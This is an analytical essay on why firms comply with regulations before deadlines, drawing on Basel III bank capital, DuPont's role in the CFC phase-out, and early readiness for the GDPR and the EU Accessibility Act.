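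The way banks raised their ratios fits the theory of signalling, which requires that early compliance cost strong banks less than weak ones. In Cohen's sample of 82 large banks, most of the increase between 2009 and 2012 came from profits that banks kept instead of paying out. A profitable bank could comply early by holding down its dividend for a few years. At the end of 2013 the large banks' remaining shortfall was €15.1 billion, and their profits that year were €419 billion. A bank without profits had to shrink its lending or sell new shares, which tends to lower the value of existing ones.

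### Whether investors were the reason

If banks were signalling, investors should have rewarded higher capital. Lenders seem to have done so. *How do markets react to tighter bank capital requirements* found that when European authorities raised an adjustable extra capital requirement, insurance against the affected banks' default became cheaper, while their share valuations did not react. *New research suggests EU bank rules boost stability* (University of St Andrews Business School, 2025) describes a study of 96 listed banks, which found that EU capital rules lowered banks' cost of debt and raised their cost of equity. Total funding costs rose by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first three months, and the increase faded within about a year.

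Both studies measure what happened when authorities raised requirements, so they do not measure the reward for complying before the deadline. They also suggest that investors wanted different things. Lenders want a thick cushion against losses, while shareholders, who provide the cushion, want a good return on it. The rating agency Fitch noted both pressures in a report on early Basel III compliance, summarised by ABF Journal. Fitch said that some of the largest banks had announced targets well above 10%, but that shareholders' demand for returns might hold ratios down.

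Supervisors also put pressure on banks. In 2011 the European Banking Authority unexpectedly told large European banks to raise more capital, years before Basel III's final deadline. Some banks that look early by Basel's timetable were therefore meeting a different requirement on time.

Habit also explains some of the early compliance. Juselius, Marques and Tarashev observe that banks have kept their ratios above the legal requirement under several sets of rules. A bank that always stayed three percentage points above the minimum would have held 7.5% when the minimum reached 4.5% in January 2015. It would have met the 2019 target four years early without trying to improve its reputation. The large banks' average ratio has kept rising since the deadline and stood at 14.1% in June 2025, according to the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*.

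The ratio was also an imperfect signal, since a bank could raise it without becoming safer. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) found that banks covered by the European Banking Authority's 2011 demand used leeway in the calculation to inflate their ratios, without a matching rise in equity or any fall in risk. If a weak bank can do this easily, investors learn less from a high ratio.

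But at least some of the capital that banks built up over the longer timetable was real. *Has regulatory capital made banks safer?* (Dautović, 2019) finds that phased-in requirements led large European banks to add equity, which made them better able to absorb losses, though the same banks also shifted towards riskier assets. *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) finds that banks also responded to the proposed Basel III rules by lobbying against them and rearranging their business to reduce the rules' effect.

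On this evidence, investor pressure probably led banks to comply earlier, but nobody can say how much earlier. Basel III applied to all the large international banks at once, so there is no similar group of exempt banks to compare them with.

### When a rule flatters the firms that comply early

One objection to both explanations is that firms comply early when a rule costs them little or makes them look good. Accounting standards are a useful test of this because many let companies adopt them before the mandatory date. A new standard can raise or lower a company's reported profit without changing its business.

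In 1981 American standard-setters changed how companies convert foreign currencies in their accounts, and gave them until 1983 to switch. In 1986 the accounting researcher Frances Ayres compared early and late adopters. Companies that switched in the first year tended to have weaker profit growth and to be closer to the limits in their loan agreements, so early adoption was not a sign of financial strength. The change raised their reported earnings, which gave them good reason to switch early.

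A later US standard required companies to record the future cost of retirees' health care on their books. Eli Amir and Amir Ziv argued in 1997 that companies with the best news about these costs would adopt the standard early and those with the worst would wait, so early adoption could be a good sign. Companies also tend to file their annual reports early when they have good news. *The timeliness of 10-K filings, financial performance, and stock returns* finds that early filers later have better earnings and higher share returns.

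Early compliers are a poor guide to how other firms would respond. Firms that found a rule easy may have complied early without any pressure, and an earlier deadline would cost the others more. This objection does not refute signalling, which works only if early compliance is cheaper for stronger firms.

Bank data show how large this group can be. In January 2014 the Basel Committee published a revised draft of a rule on stable long-term funding. Of the 208 banks that supplied figures for December 2013, 78% already met it. Some may have been preparing since 2010, when the first version came out, but many probably had little to change.

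The objection is weaker where the firms that a rule hits hardest are the ones that act. Fritsch and Siedlarek (2022), in *How Do Banks Respond to Capital Regulation?*, looked for this among American banks. Basel III changed how banks calculate their capital ratios, so a bank's ratio could fall even if its business stayed the same. The researchers estimated this change for each bank and checked whether the banks whose ratios fell most did more to raise them. They left out banks with more than $50 billion of assets, for which new stress tests mattered more.

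Among regional banks with assets of $10 billion to $50 billion, those whose capital ratios would fall under the new rules raised their capital relative to the others. They did so before US agencies proposed their version of the rules in June 2012, and well before the rules began to apply in 2015. This early compliance is consistent with pressure from investors, though a bank that wanted to spread the work over several years might have done the same.

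Small banks, with assets of $500 million to $10 billion, did not respond to the overall change in their ratios. Investor pressure could explain the difference, since small banks generally raise less money from bond and share markets. But small banks may also have lacked the staff to work out what an international agreement would mean for them.

Small banks did react to Basel III's sharp limit on how much of the value of mortgage servicing rights could count towards capital. These are rights to collect mortgage payments for a fee. Small and regional banks with more of these rights raised their capital ratios, but only after the US proposal of June 2012. The Basel text had contained a very similar limit since 2010, and Fritsch and Siedlarek conclude that banks may not have expected the US rules to include it.

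## Complying early to influence the rules

Cost, coordination and reputation explain how firms respond to a rule they treat as fixed. But firms often prepare for a rule while officials are still deciding on it, and what firms do in the meantime can change the decision. A firm may act early to stop a law from passing, to get a milder standard, or to get a stricter one that hurts its competitors.

### Acting first so that no law follows

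Forestalling is voluntary action meant to make a rule unnecessary, weaker or later. Economists often call it preemption, a term US lawyers use for the power of federal law to displace state law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model of forestalling around the money and effort it takes citizens to get regulation. People who want less pollution must find each other, raise money and lobby before any official acts.

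In the model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then see the result and decide whether organising is worth the cost. If they organise, a regulator sets a mandatory cut. When choosing their voluntary cut, firms therefore have to predict whether citizens will organise.

Suppose organising would cost citizens $3 million and lead to a mandatory 40% pollution cut that they value at $10 million. If firms do nothing, citizens gain a net $7 million by organising, so they do it. But suppose firms first cut pollution by 20%, and citizens value that at $7 million because the first cuts remove the worst pollution. Organising would then bring only another $3 million in benefits, which is no more than it costs, so citizens don't organise.

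In this example, the voluntary cut has to be worth $10 million minus the cost of organising. If organising cost $8 million, a cut worth $2 million would be enough. If it cost more than $10 million, firms could safely do nothing. We should therefore expect firms to make the largest voluntary cuts where citizens can organise cheaply.

Citizens end up with $7 million, the same as if they had paid for a campaign and won it. Firms gain because a 20% cut is cheaper than a 40% cut. But pollution ends up a third higher than it would have been under the law. Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of influencing policy is counted.

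To test the model, they used the growth of conservation groups as a measure of how serious the threat of regulation was. They found that US firms released less toxic pollution when more people joined these groups, as the model predicts. But customers and employees may also care more about pollution where conservation groups are growing, and a firm worried only about its reputation would then behave the same way.

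*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence that voluntary action reduces the demand for laws. In its experiments, fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments show that firms can forestall regulation this way, but not how often they intend to.

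Forestalling a law requires every firm to take part, but each would rather leave the job to the others. If one company in an industry of ten cuts its pollution, it pays the whole cost of doing so, while all ten benefit from avoiding the law. Forestalling should therefore be most common in industries with only a few firms, or with a trade association strong enough to get every firm to take part.

Firms may comply without a threat. Chang and Sokol surveyed 432 large Taiwanese firms about programmes to prevent breaches of competition law. Encouragement from the competition authority led more firms to set up programmes than enforcement did, although large fines worked better than other kinds of prosecution. But a firm can set up a programme without changing how it competes, so the survey results may partly reflect symbolic compliance.

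### Committing to a product before the standard exists

Even when a standard is certain to come, a firm may be able to weaken it by moving first. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market with two firms, one of which sells a better product, where a regulator is about to set a minimum quality. If the firm with the better product can commit to its quality level first, the regulator chooses a weaker minimum, and society as a whole is worse off.

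A leading firm that exceeds the expected standard early can cause the regulator to set a weaker one, even though the firm looks like a good example to the rest. Suppose a stricter minimum would cost society 5. It would improve the cheaper product, which is worth 4, and push the leading firm to improve its own product to stay ahead, which is worth 3. The total benefit of 7 justifies the cost. But if the leader has already fixed its design and built its factory, the stricter minimum improves only the cheaper product. The benefit of 4 is then less than the cost, so the regulator sets a weaker minimum.

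The leader gains because its competitor stays further behind. The leader may also win public praise for exceeding a standard it helped to weaken. The result depends on the leader's commitment to its design, since a regulator would ignore a design that the leader could easily change.

Firms can also influence a standard by holding back innovation. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator who announces a standard, sees how much firms reduce the cost of meeting it, and then revises it. A monopolist has a reason to innovate less, because success would bring a stricter standard. Analysts have accused US carmakers of doing this in the 1970s. When firms compete, however, a stricter standard also hurts less prepared competitors, which gives the leader a reason to innovate more.

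### Making the rule expensive for competitors

The idea that a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A firm that tries to drive out competitors by cutting prices loses money at once and may never earn it back. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, and it can raise its own price or sell more straight away. A compulsory product standard can raise competitors' costs at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

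A standard can be profitable even when it costs the leading firm something. Salop and Scheffman consider one large firm and many small competitors. The large firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. With straight-line supply and demand, the price rises by

s / (s + d) × the increase in competitors' cost per unit,

where s is how many more units competitors supply when the price rises by $1, and d is how many fewer units customers buy.

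Suppose a new standard adds $4 to competitors' cost per unit and $2 to the large firm's. If s is 30 and d is 10, the price rises by three-quarters of $4, or $3, and the large firm gains $1 per unit. If customers more readily stop buying when the price rises, so that d is 90, the price rises by only $1 and the large firm loses $1 per unit. This strategy therefore suits products that customers cannot easily do without.

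It also needs a lead that competitors cannot copy. In Puller's simulations, firms innovate less as it becomes easier for others to imitate them. The standard also depends on the size of the lead. If competitors' costs are only somewhat higher, the regulator keeps the standard low to preserve competition. If their costs are much higher, the leader may innovate enough that the regulator sets a strict standard, which drives the others out. If the cost gap is extreme, the regulator abandons the standard.

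Puller's clearest example is the oil company Unocal. In June 1991 Unocal gave California's air regulator research showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. That November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not mentioned. Courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Unocal had kept quiet about the patent to get the standard it wanted.

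### DuPont and the end of CFCs

The best-known case, DuPont's support for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is more ambiguous. Manufacturers once used these chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted most restrictions for the next twelve years. In September 1986 it backed international limits, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to cut CFC production by half.

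In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs entirely. This went well beyond the Montreal Protocol, whose first limits had not yet taken effect.

In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had made little money since the 1970s, when Americans stopped using them in spray cans and the industry was left with too many factories. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were hard to make, so only a few large companies could compete. Buyers would barely notice the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But few customers would switch while cheap CFCs were still available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

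Some later evidence fits this reading. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and the US government then moved its deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, and the head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 about the large market for alternatives.

Patent data provide evidence against a stronger version of the story, in which the industry had already developed CFC substitutes and was hiding them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted US patents that mentioned any of 14 substitutes. Companies with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the number of patents was low and flat before that year and then rose gradually.

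Dugoua also compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Relative to these, patents on substitutes rose by about 400%, or by about 135% using a second method. The treaty therefore seems to have caused much of the research, which is good evidence against a secret breakthrough. DuPont may still have expected to develop substitutes faster than its rivals once the research began. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to restart the work in 1986, before the treaty. It spent over $45 million in 1989.

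DuPont's behaviour in the negotiations is harder to reconcile with a plan to hurt competitors. It wanted twenty to thirty years to replace CFCs, while the EPA was pushing for ten. It also had a defensive reason to support a treaty, which would bind European producers as well as American ones. US producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of American restrictions on spray cans, while European producers carried on selling. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager thought strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

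DuPont did not control what followed. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits from scarcer CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, scheduling an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Electronics companies had been buying DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

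DuPont probably came to support limits on CFCs because it expected regulation anyway, and the chance to profit from substitutes made the change easier. Its support then helped make the rules stricter, because governments could see that the largest producer thought a phase-out was possible.

### How banks reduced their exposure to Basel III

Single cases like DuPont's are easy to interpret in several ways. The study of Basel III by Hendricks and colleagues follows many banks facing the same proposal, a sharp limit on mortgage servicing rights. In December 2009 the Basel Committee proposed to cap these rights at 10% of a bank's Tier 1 capital, its main cushion against losses. It also proposed to treat them as two and a half times as risky as before.

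*Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty*, the 2016 draft by Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues, compared banks already above the 10% cap with banks below it, since the cap would hurt the first group most. The researchers read more than 2,800 comment letters to the Basel Committee and the US Federal Reserve, and found that banks above the cap were more likely to oppose it. These banks also lowered the values they reported for their servicing rights, which managers have some freedom to set because such rights rarely have a market price. They serviced fewer mortgages and made fewer loans to sell on, too.

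In the draft, all these changes had begun by December 2010, before the Basel Committee agreed on its final terms, and they generally grew over the next four years. The draft concluded that banks lobbied and adapted at the same time. The published version found that lobbying and reporting changes came first and business changes came later. Both versions found that banks lobbied, changed their reporting and changed their business before the rule was final.

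This order makes sense if banks value being able to reverse their decisions. A letter takes little effort, and a valuation can change next quarter, but a bank that sells part of its business may not get it back. In March 2026, Dohnert reported in *Revamped Basel Proposal Not Attractive Enough for Banks* that new US guidelines would drop the capital deduction for banks with too many servicing rights. Any bank that sold its rights because of the cap did so to meet a limit that may not last.

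Much of what these banks did was not early compliance in any useful sense. Suppose a bank has $100 million of capital and servicing rights worth $12 million, or 12% of its capital. The table shows three ways to reduce that share to 10%.

| Action | Servicing rights ($ million) | Capital ($ million) | Ratio | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $20 million of new capital | 12.0 | 120.0 | 10.0% | The bank can absorb larger losses |
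| Sell $2 million of rights | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.0% | Another firm carries some of the risk |
| Value the same rights 20% lower | 9.6 | 97.6 | 9.8% | Only the accounts |

All three satisfy the cap, but some serve its purpose better than others. Selling rights may be part of what the regulators wanted, since many people blamed the financial crisis on the practice of making mortgages to sell on. But if the buyer is a company outside the banking rules, the sale only moves the risk. Reducing exposure makes a rule apply to less of what a firm does, while complying means changing what the firm does in the way the rule intends. Researchers who look only at the ratio would count both as early compliance.

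This also helps reconcile the study with the finding that small and regional banks with many servicing rights raised their capital ratios only after the US proposal of June 2012. A bank could shrink or revalue its rights in 2010 and wait to build capital, which was more expensive, until the US rule was clearer.

### What firms can still influence after enactment

Once a law is enacted, firms can no longer prevent it, but they can comply early in the strict sense. The law may still leave important details open. It might require "appropriate" security and rely on an agency to explain what that means in guidance. Technical committees may write the detailed standards, and the law may call for a code of practice, as the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose AI models. Legislators can also change the compliance dates.

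A firm that complies early can show officials a working security system. Officials can then see that the system is practical and may describe it as the normal way to comply. Competitors would then have to copy a design that the first firm chose to suit itself. Lutz and colleagues warn that this is a danger when there is a long delay between a law that calls for new rules and the rules themselves.

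The ozone treaty shows how such choices can affect later rules. The 1987 text did not limit HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. After governments signed it, DuPont and two other producers invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone. The British company ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and told its government that an early switch was feasible. Falkner argues that these investments caused the US and European positions to diverge. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted to phase out some of the substitutes early, while the United States was more cautious.

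Firms can also pressure an authority to relax a compliance deadline by not preparing for it. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, considers rules that need heavy investment before they take effect. If firms have not invested by then, enforcing the rule can be very costly for society, so the authority may not enforce it. This works best if no firm prepares, because a single firm that complies early shows that the others could have done so too.

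A firm that has already paid to comply also has a new reason to defend the deadline. If legislators postpone or repeal the rule, competitors that waited save money and the early firm gains nothing. Early compliers may therefore come to support a law they once opposed.

Firms may also hope to influence how closely an authority watches them. Many studies have found high compliance where inspections are rare, which is puzzling if firms comply only for fear of being caught. *Anticipatory Compliance and Effective Regulatory Activity* (Bose, 1995) offers one explanation, which is that firms have a reason to behave well first if the authority decides how much to inspect after seeing how many violations occur. In Bose's model, this produces more compliance with fewer inspections than if both sides chose at the same time. Bose uses "anticipatory" to mean that firms anticipate the inspectors' response,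 so the argument applies to laws already in force. A firm might still comply early if it expects the authority to choose its first targets based on what it sees before the application date.

### Telling influence apart from other motives

Firms rarely admit that they are trying to shape a rule, so researchers have to infer it from what they do.

| Evidence | Cost | Reputation | Political influence |
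|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm acts | When the work is cheapest or needs a long lead time | When customers or investors are worried | Before officials make a decision |
| Whom it tells | Nobody in particular | Customers and investors | Legislators, regulators and standards committees |
| What it does first | The steps that save most by starting early | The steps that outsiders can see | The steps that officials could copy into the rule, or accept instead of one |
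| What it says about the rule | Asks for cheaper or more certain rules | Supports its aims in public | Says it is unnecessary, or asks for terms that the firm already meets |

How a firm responds to changes in a rule's odds is especially useful for identifying its motive. A firm that cares only about cost should prepare more as the rule becomes more certain, whereas a firm that hopes to forestall the rule should do most while the outcome is open and stop once the rule is certain to pass or certain to fail. Chang and colleagues found that, among US federal proposals, costs rose more for the rules that were more likely to pass. This fits the cost motive better than the forestalling motive, at least for the average rule.

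The two political motives should also lead firms to behave differently. Forestalling a law requires most of an industry to act together, and the firms would probably argue that no law is needed. A firm trying to raise its competitors' costs would probably break with its trade association and ask for a stricter rule or an earlier date. DuPont did some of both. It waited for the industry's alliance to announce support for limits in 1986, but announced its phase-out alone in 1988, which worried the CFC users who had been its allies.

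Lobbying by a firm that complies early is weak evidence that it complied to influence the rule. The banks above the Basel cap lobbied against it while they prepared for it, as a firm would if it opposed the rule but expected it to pass. The draft study also found that banks moved faster when they had more to gain from signalling to outsiders or were surer that the rule would cover them. The same banks were therefore probably responding to cost, reputation and politics at once.

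## How many firms complied early with data protection and accessibility rules

Banks met Basel III years early, but large international banks are few and closely supervised, and sceptics doubt that early compliance is common enough to need explaining. Two EU laws, the GDPR and the European Accessibility Act, are a better test of how ordinary firms behave. The GDPR gave firms two years' notice. The Accessibility Act, which requires online shops and many other consumer services to work for people with disabilities, gave firms six years' notice, from its adoption in 2019 until it applied on 28 June 2025.

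### What firms reported about the GDPR

The largest count of who was ready for the GDPR comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who manage privacy in organisations. *Timelines and budgets for GDPR compliance*, by IAPP researcher Müge Fazlioglu, combines 12 surveys with 10,247 respondents in total.

| When the organisation complied, or expected to | Share of respondents |
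|---|---|
| Fully, before 25 May 2018 | 6% |
| Fully, by 25 May 2018 | 35% |
| Partly by that date, and fully later | 32% |
| Not by that date, and had not started or prepared | 9% |
| Did not know | 18% |

The study's text gives 36% and 17%, but its chart shows 35% and 18%. About two in five respondents had met the deadline or expected to, and only about one in seven of those said their organisation was in the early group.

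The 6% could be too low or too high. No two surveys used the same wording, and Fazlioglu had to sort 28 different answers into these five groups. If a survey only let people answer "on or before the deadline", its early firms were counted in the second row, which would make the 6% too low. It could be too high because most of the answers were predictions, which tend to be optimistic. A company that told Dell's researchers in September 2016 that it would be ready still had twenty months to fall behind. At least 92% of all respondents answered before May 2018, and only one of the 12 surveys, with 262 respondents, clearly took place after the deadline.

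One survey, by the software company TITUS and ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, collected 5,525 of the 10,247 responses, more than half. Ten of the twelve surveys asked about timing. Fazlioglu weighted each survey by its size, so if this was one of the ten, its answers counted for more than all the others combined.

Surveys before and after the GDPR deadline suggest that firms were too optimistic. In February 2018 the Ponemon Institute surveyed about 1,000 people at American and European companies for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The firm's lawyers reported through the IAPP that 52% expected to comply by the deadline and 40% expected to be late. Later that year, the *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report* (IAPP, 2018) found that 56% of 550 privacy professionals said their organisation did not yet comply, and 19% said it never fully would.

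The two surveys sampled different groups, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of optimism. The second survey went to subscribers of a privacy newsletter, whose employers had at least hired someone to do the work and were probably better prepared than most. But a specialist notices gaps that a chief executive would miss, and "fully compliant" is a demanding standard for a company with decades of customer records on paper.

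### What changed on websites

Websites provide better evidence because researchers can date the changes themselves. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) covered the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 EU countries, 6,759 sites in all. The researchers scanned the sites at least monthly from January to October 2018 and used archived copies to trace privacy policies back to March 2016.

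Half of the sites (50.4%) updated their privacy policies in the weeks before the GDPR deadline of 25 May 2018. More than 60% had made no change in 2016 or 2017, and about 15% made none between the law's enactment and the deadline. Another 118 sites, which had not changed their policies since early 2016, updated them in the month after the deadline. A separate study, *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018), found that more than 45% of 6,278 English-language policies changed between March and July 2018.

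Firms that updated their privacy policies late may still have started compliance work early. A policy describes what a company does with data, so a careful company would change its practices before publishing a new one. A promise in 2017 that customers could take their data elsewhere would have been false until the company's systems could export the data. Firms in the IAPP's 2018 report had spent an average of $1.3 million on compliance the year before and expected to spend another $1.8 million, which suggests that some of the work began earlier. Policies also grew well before the final rush, from an average of about 2,100 words in March 2016 to 3,000 in March 2018 and 3,600 by late May, although the 2016 figure comes from a smaller set of archived pages.

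Some apparent early compliance had little to do with the GDPR. Nearly 80% of the sites Degeling and colleagues studied already had a privacy policy in January 2018, and the share rose by only five points by the deadline. Sites were also switching to encrypted connections, which help keep personal data secure. The share using them by default rose from 60% in December 2017 to 80% in November 2018. It rose by 1.9 points in an average month and by 3.9 points around the deadline. The law may therefore have sped up the change a little, but someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute all 20 points to it.

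The clearest change was in cookie notices, the banners that tell visitors a site will store small files on their device, often to track them. The share of sites with a notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% by the end of May, but only to 63.2% by October. Most sites without a notice at the deadline still had none five months later.

It is hard to tell which of these sites complied early with the GDPR, because an older EU law already required consent for most cookies. Between January and May, the share of sites with a notice rose from 17% to 88% among those with Irish addresses, and from 85% to 88% among those with Dutch ones. The Dutch sites had probably put up their notices because of the older law, so the January gap doesn't show that Dutch firms had prepared for the GDPR earlier than Irish ones.

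### Whether the consent notices met the law

Under the GDPR, a site that relies on consent must obtain it through a free and active choice before collecting data. Most sites that put up a notice went on tracking people as before. Degeling and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 outside tracking services per site in January and found no significant change by June. They found only 37 sites that had begun to ask for explicit consent before tracking anyone. Seventy-three sites had a cookie notice but no privacy policy, so visitors learned that the site was collecting data but could not find out what data.

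Sixteen months after the deadline, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) checked the notices in more detail in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. They searched the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK for the five most common consent tools, which are ready-made pop-ups from outside suppliers. They were able to analyse 680 sites and tested each against three basic legal conditions.

| Condition | Sites that met it |
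|---|---|
| The visitor has to do something to consent, such as clicking a button | 67.5% |
| No optional boxes are already ticked | 43.8% |
| Rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything | 12.6% |
| All three | 11.8% |

Nearly every site that made rejection easy also met the other two conditions. The reject button was therefore the main obstacle to compliance, and it is also the part of the notice that lowers consent the most. In an experiment with 40 American volunteers, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and young, but if the effect is close to that size, a site with a million visitors could track about 200,000 more of them by removing the button from the first page.

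This is a fairly clear case of symbolic compliance, since the site displays the notice but doesn't give visitors the choice the law intends. At most 11.8% of the sites in the sample complied fully, because a notice could pass all three tests and still break other rules. The figure doesn't apply to the web as a whole, because the sample excluded sites that track nobody and so need no consent tool.

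Some sites may have failed because they couldn't do better. Degeling and colleagues tested 28 consent tools and found that many lacked features the GDPR requires. For security reasons, browsers also stop a website from deleting another company's cookies, so if a visitor withdraws consent, the site has to rely on that company to cooperate. But these limits do not excuse a ticked box or a missing button. Four of the five tools that Nouwens and colleagues studied had at least a few customers who met all three conditions.

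The choice of supplier made a large difference. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used Quantcast's tool. None of Quantcast's customers in the sample treated browsing alone as consent, whereas more than 70% of the sites using a rival tool, OneTrust, did. A single supplier can therefore affect how close many firms come to compliance.

The longer privacy policies were also a mixed improvement. Linden and colleagues scored policies on seven requirements drawn from the British regulator's guidance. On the average requirement, 15% of EU websites' policies improved and 10% got worse. Some companies covered more topics but described each more vaguely.

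### Six years' notice for accessible shops

The European Accessibility Act is a directive, so national parliaments had to write it into their own laws, and firms had the final national text for less than the full six years. In Germany, most of the duties applied from 28 June 2025 with no further grace period, according to *BFSG im Onlinehandel* (2025) by bevh, the online retailers' association. Some products and services have until June 2030, and videos and documents that a site published before the 2025 deadline can be exempt.

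The charity Aktion Mensch and Google tested Germany's most visited online shops in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with help from specialist partners and testers with disabilities. According to heise online's *Most online stores exclude customers with disabilities*, testers in 2024 first tried to use each shop with only a keyboard, as many people who cannot see the screen or control a mouse need to do. Shops that passed then underwent up to seven more checks, such as whether the text had enough contrast. One tester, Sophie Geiken, could not add a red dress she wanted to the basket because she could not select a size without a mouse.

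| Test | Shops tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78 | 17 worked by keyboard (22%) |
| 2024 | 71 | 15 worked by keyboard (21%) |
| June 2025 | 65 | About a third accessible, or a fifth "fully" accessible |

The 2023 figure comes from the guide *Barrierefreiheit im E-Commerce*, which reports that 61 of the 78 shops failed. Two of the partners described the 2025 result differently. Stiftung Pfennigparade's *Pfennigparade berät Unternehmen bei der Umsetzung des Barrierefreiheitsstärkungsgesetzes* (2025) reported that two-thirds of the shops were inaccessible, while Tauchnitz (2025), in *UDG Supports the Accessibility Report 2025*, wrote that only a fifth were fully accessible. Both can be right if about one shop in seven met some but not all of the criteria.

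On the more generous figure, the number of accessible shops rose from 15 to about 22 in the last year before the deadline. Part of that increase could come from changes in the sample, because the testers drew up a new list of popular shops each year. On the stricter figure, there may have been no progress. On either figure, most of Germany's best-known online shops were not ready when the partners presented the results, eleven days before the law applied.

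Reported progress before then may reflect changes at only a few sites. As a positive example, Schäfer (2024) reports in *PIA UDG Supports the 2024 Accessibility Report* that 93% of the sites examined met a criterion called "Name, Role, Value", up from 71% a year earlier. The criterion tests whether a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, can tell what each button is for. If the testers applied it only to shops that had passed the keyboard stage, the percentages match 14 of 15 shops in 2024 and 12 of 17 in 2023, a difference of two shops.

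Other tests found different compliance rates but a similar overall pattern. heise online's *99 percent of online stores are not accessible* describes an automated check in which only 28 of almost 2,500 German shops' home pages met the requirements. The consultancy valantic (2024) found in December 2024 that 35% of leading German shops met the usual technical guidelines, compared with 17% in Switzerland. Because Switzerland is outside the EU, this gap suggests, but only weakly, that the law had persuaded some German shops to act early. German shops may have been ahead before 2019, and Swiss shops that sell to EU customers must also follow EU rules.

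Firms began to hurry as the deadline approached. On 17 June 2025 Tauchnitz's employer, the digital agency UDG, told businesses to book quickly because so many were asking for help. If the cost explanation is right, specialists should raise their prices in such a rush, but UDG was offering its audit for €6,900 instead of the usual €9,000. One agency's special offer is only slight evidence that a late start did not have to be expensive.

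### How much changed once the duty applied

After the law took effect, the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, checked about 100 of the largest Dutch online shops, along with the biggest telecom and energy companies. ACM reports in *Majority of large online stores are not accessible for customers with disabilities* that people using assistive technology, such as a screen reader, could not place an order on 61% of the sites. A further 33% had serious problems that made ordering much harder. About 6% had neither problem, even though all the companies checked could easily afford the work.

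ACM also commissioned a study of what shop owners knew and had done about accessibility. Most planned to make their sites accessible but said they lacked time, money and technical skill, and many were unsure what the law required. Those who had started made the simple changes first.

In April 2026, people with intellectual disabilities and students from a Vienna university tested everyday websites for the Austrian disability organisation Lebenshilfe. The sites largely failed to meet the accessibility law's requirements, according to the organisation's report *Ein Jahr Barrierefreiheits-Gesetz* (2026). The test was small and put particular weight on plain language, so it does not give a national compliance rate. The Hilfsgemeinschaft der Blinden und Sehschwachen Österreichs (2026), an association of blind and partially sighted people, also concluded that apps and online shops needed a lot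 of improvement.

There is some evidence of improvement. Gisma's *Accessibility Check 2026* (2026) ran the same automated test on 245 German websites, ranging from universities to football clubs, in March 2025 and again about a year later. The share that passed in full rose from 6.5% (16 sites) to 11.8% (29 sites). The deadline fell between the two tests, so they do not show how many of the 13 extra sites met it. The German shop tests, by contrast, found no increase between 2023 and 2024.

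### Who was early, and with what

In the Ponemon survey, financial companies reported the highest readiness for the GDPR, followed by technology companies and energy firms. Retailers, manufacturers and service companies reported the lowest. Financial companies may have had less to change because they already worked under strict rules on customer data. Technology companies often handle data for other businesses and, like Microsoft, could win customers by being ready.

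The IAPP's 2018 report offers some support for the supply-chain explanation. Privacy professionals named business partners' demands as one of the main reasons for having a privacy programme. Companies that sell to other businesses were far more likely to employ full-time privacy staff than those that sell to consumers.

Small firms were the least ready, as one would expect if much of the cost is fixed. Readiness was highest among companies with 5,000 to 25,000 employees and fell among larger ones. The largest companies may have lagged because they had more old systems to search and more departments to persuade. Cost was probably not the reason, since the IAPP found that the basic cost of privacy compliance was similar for a company with 5,000 employees and one with 50,000.

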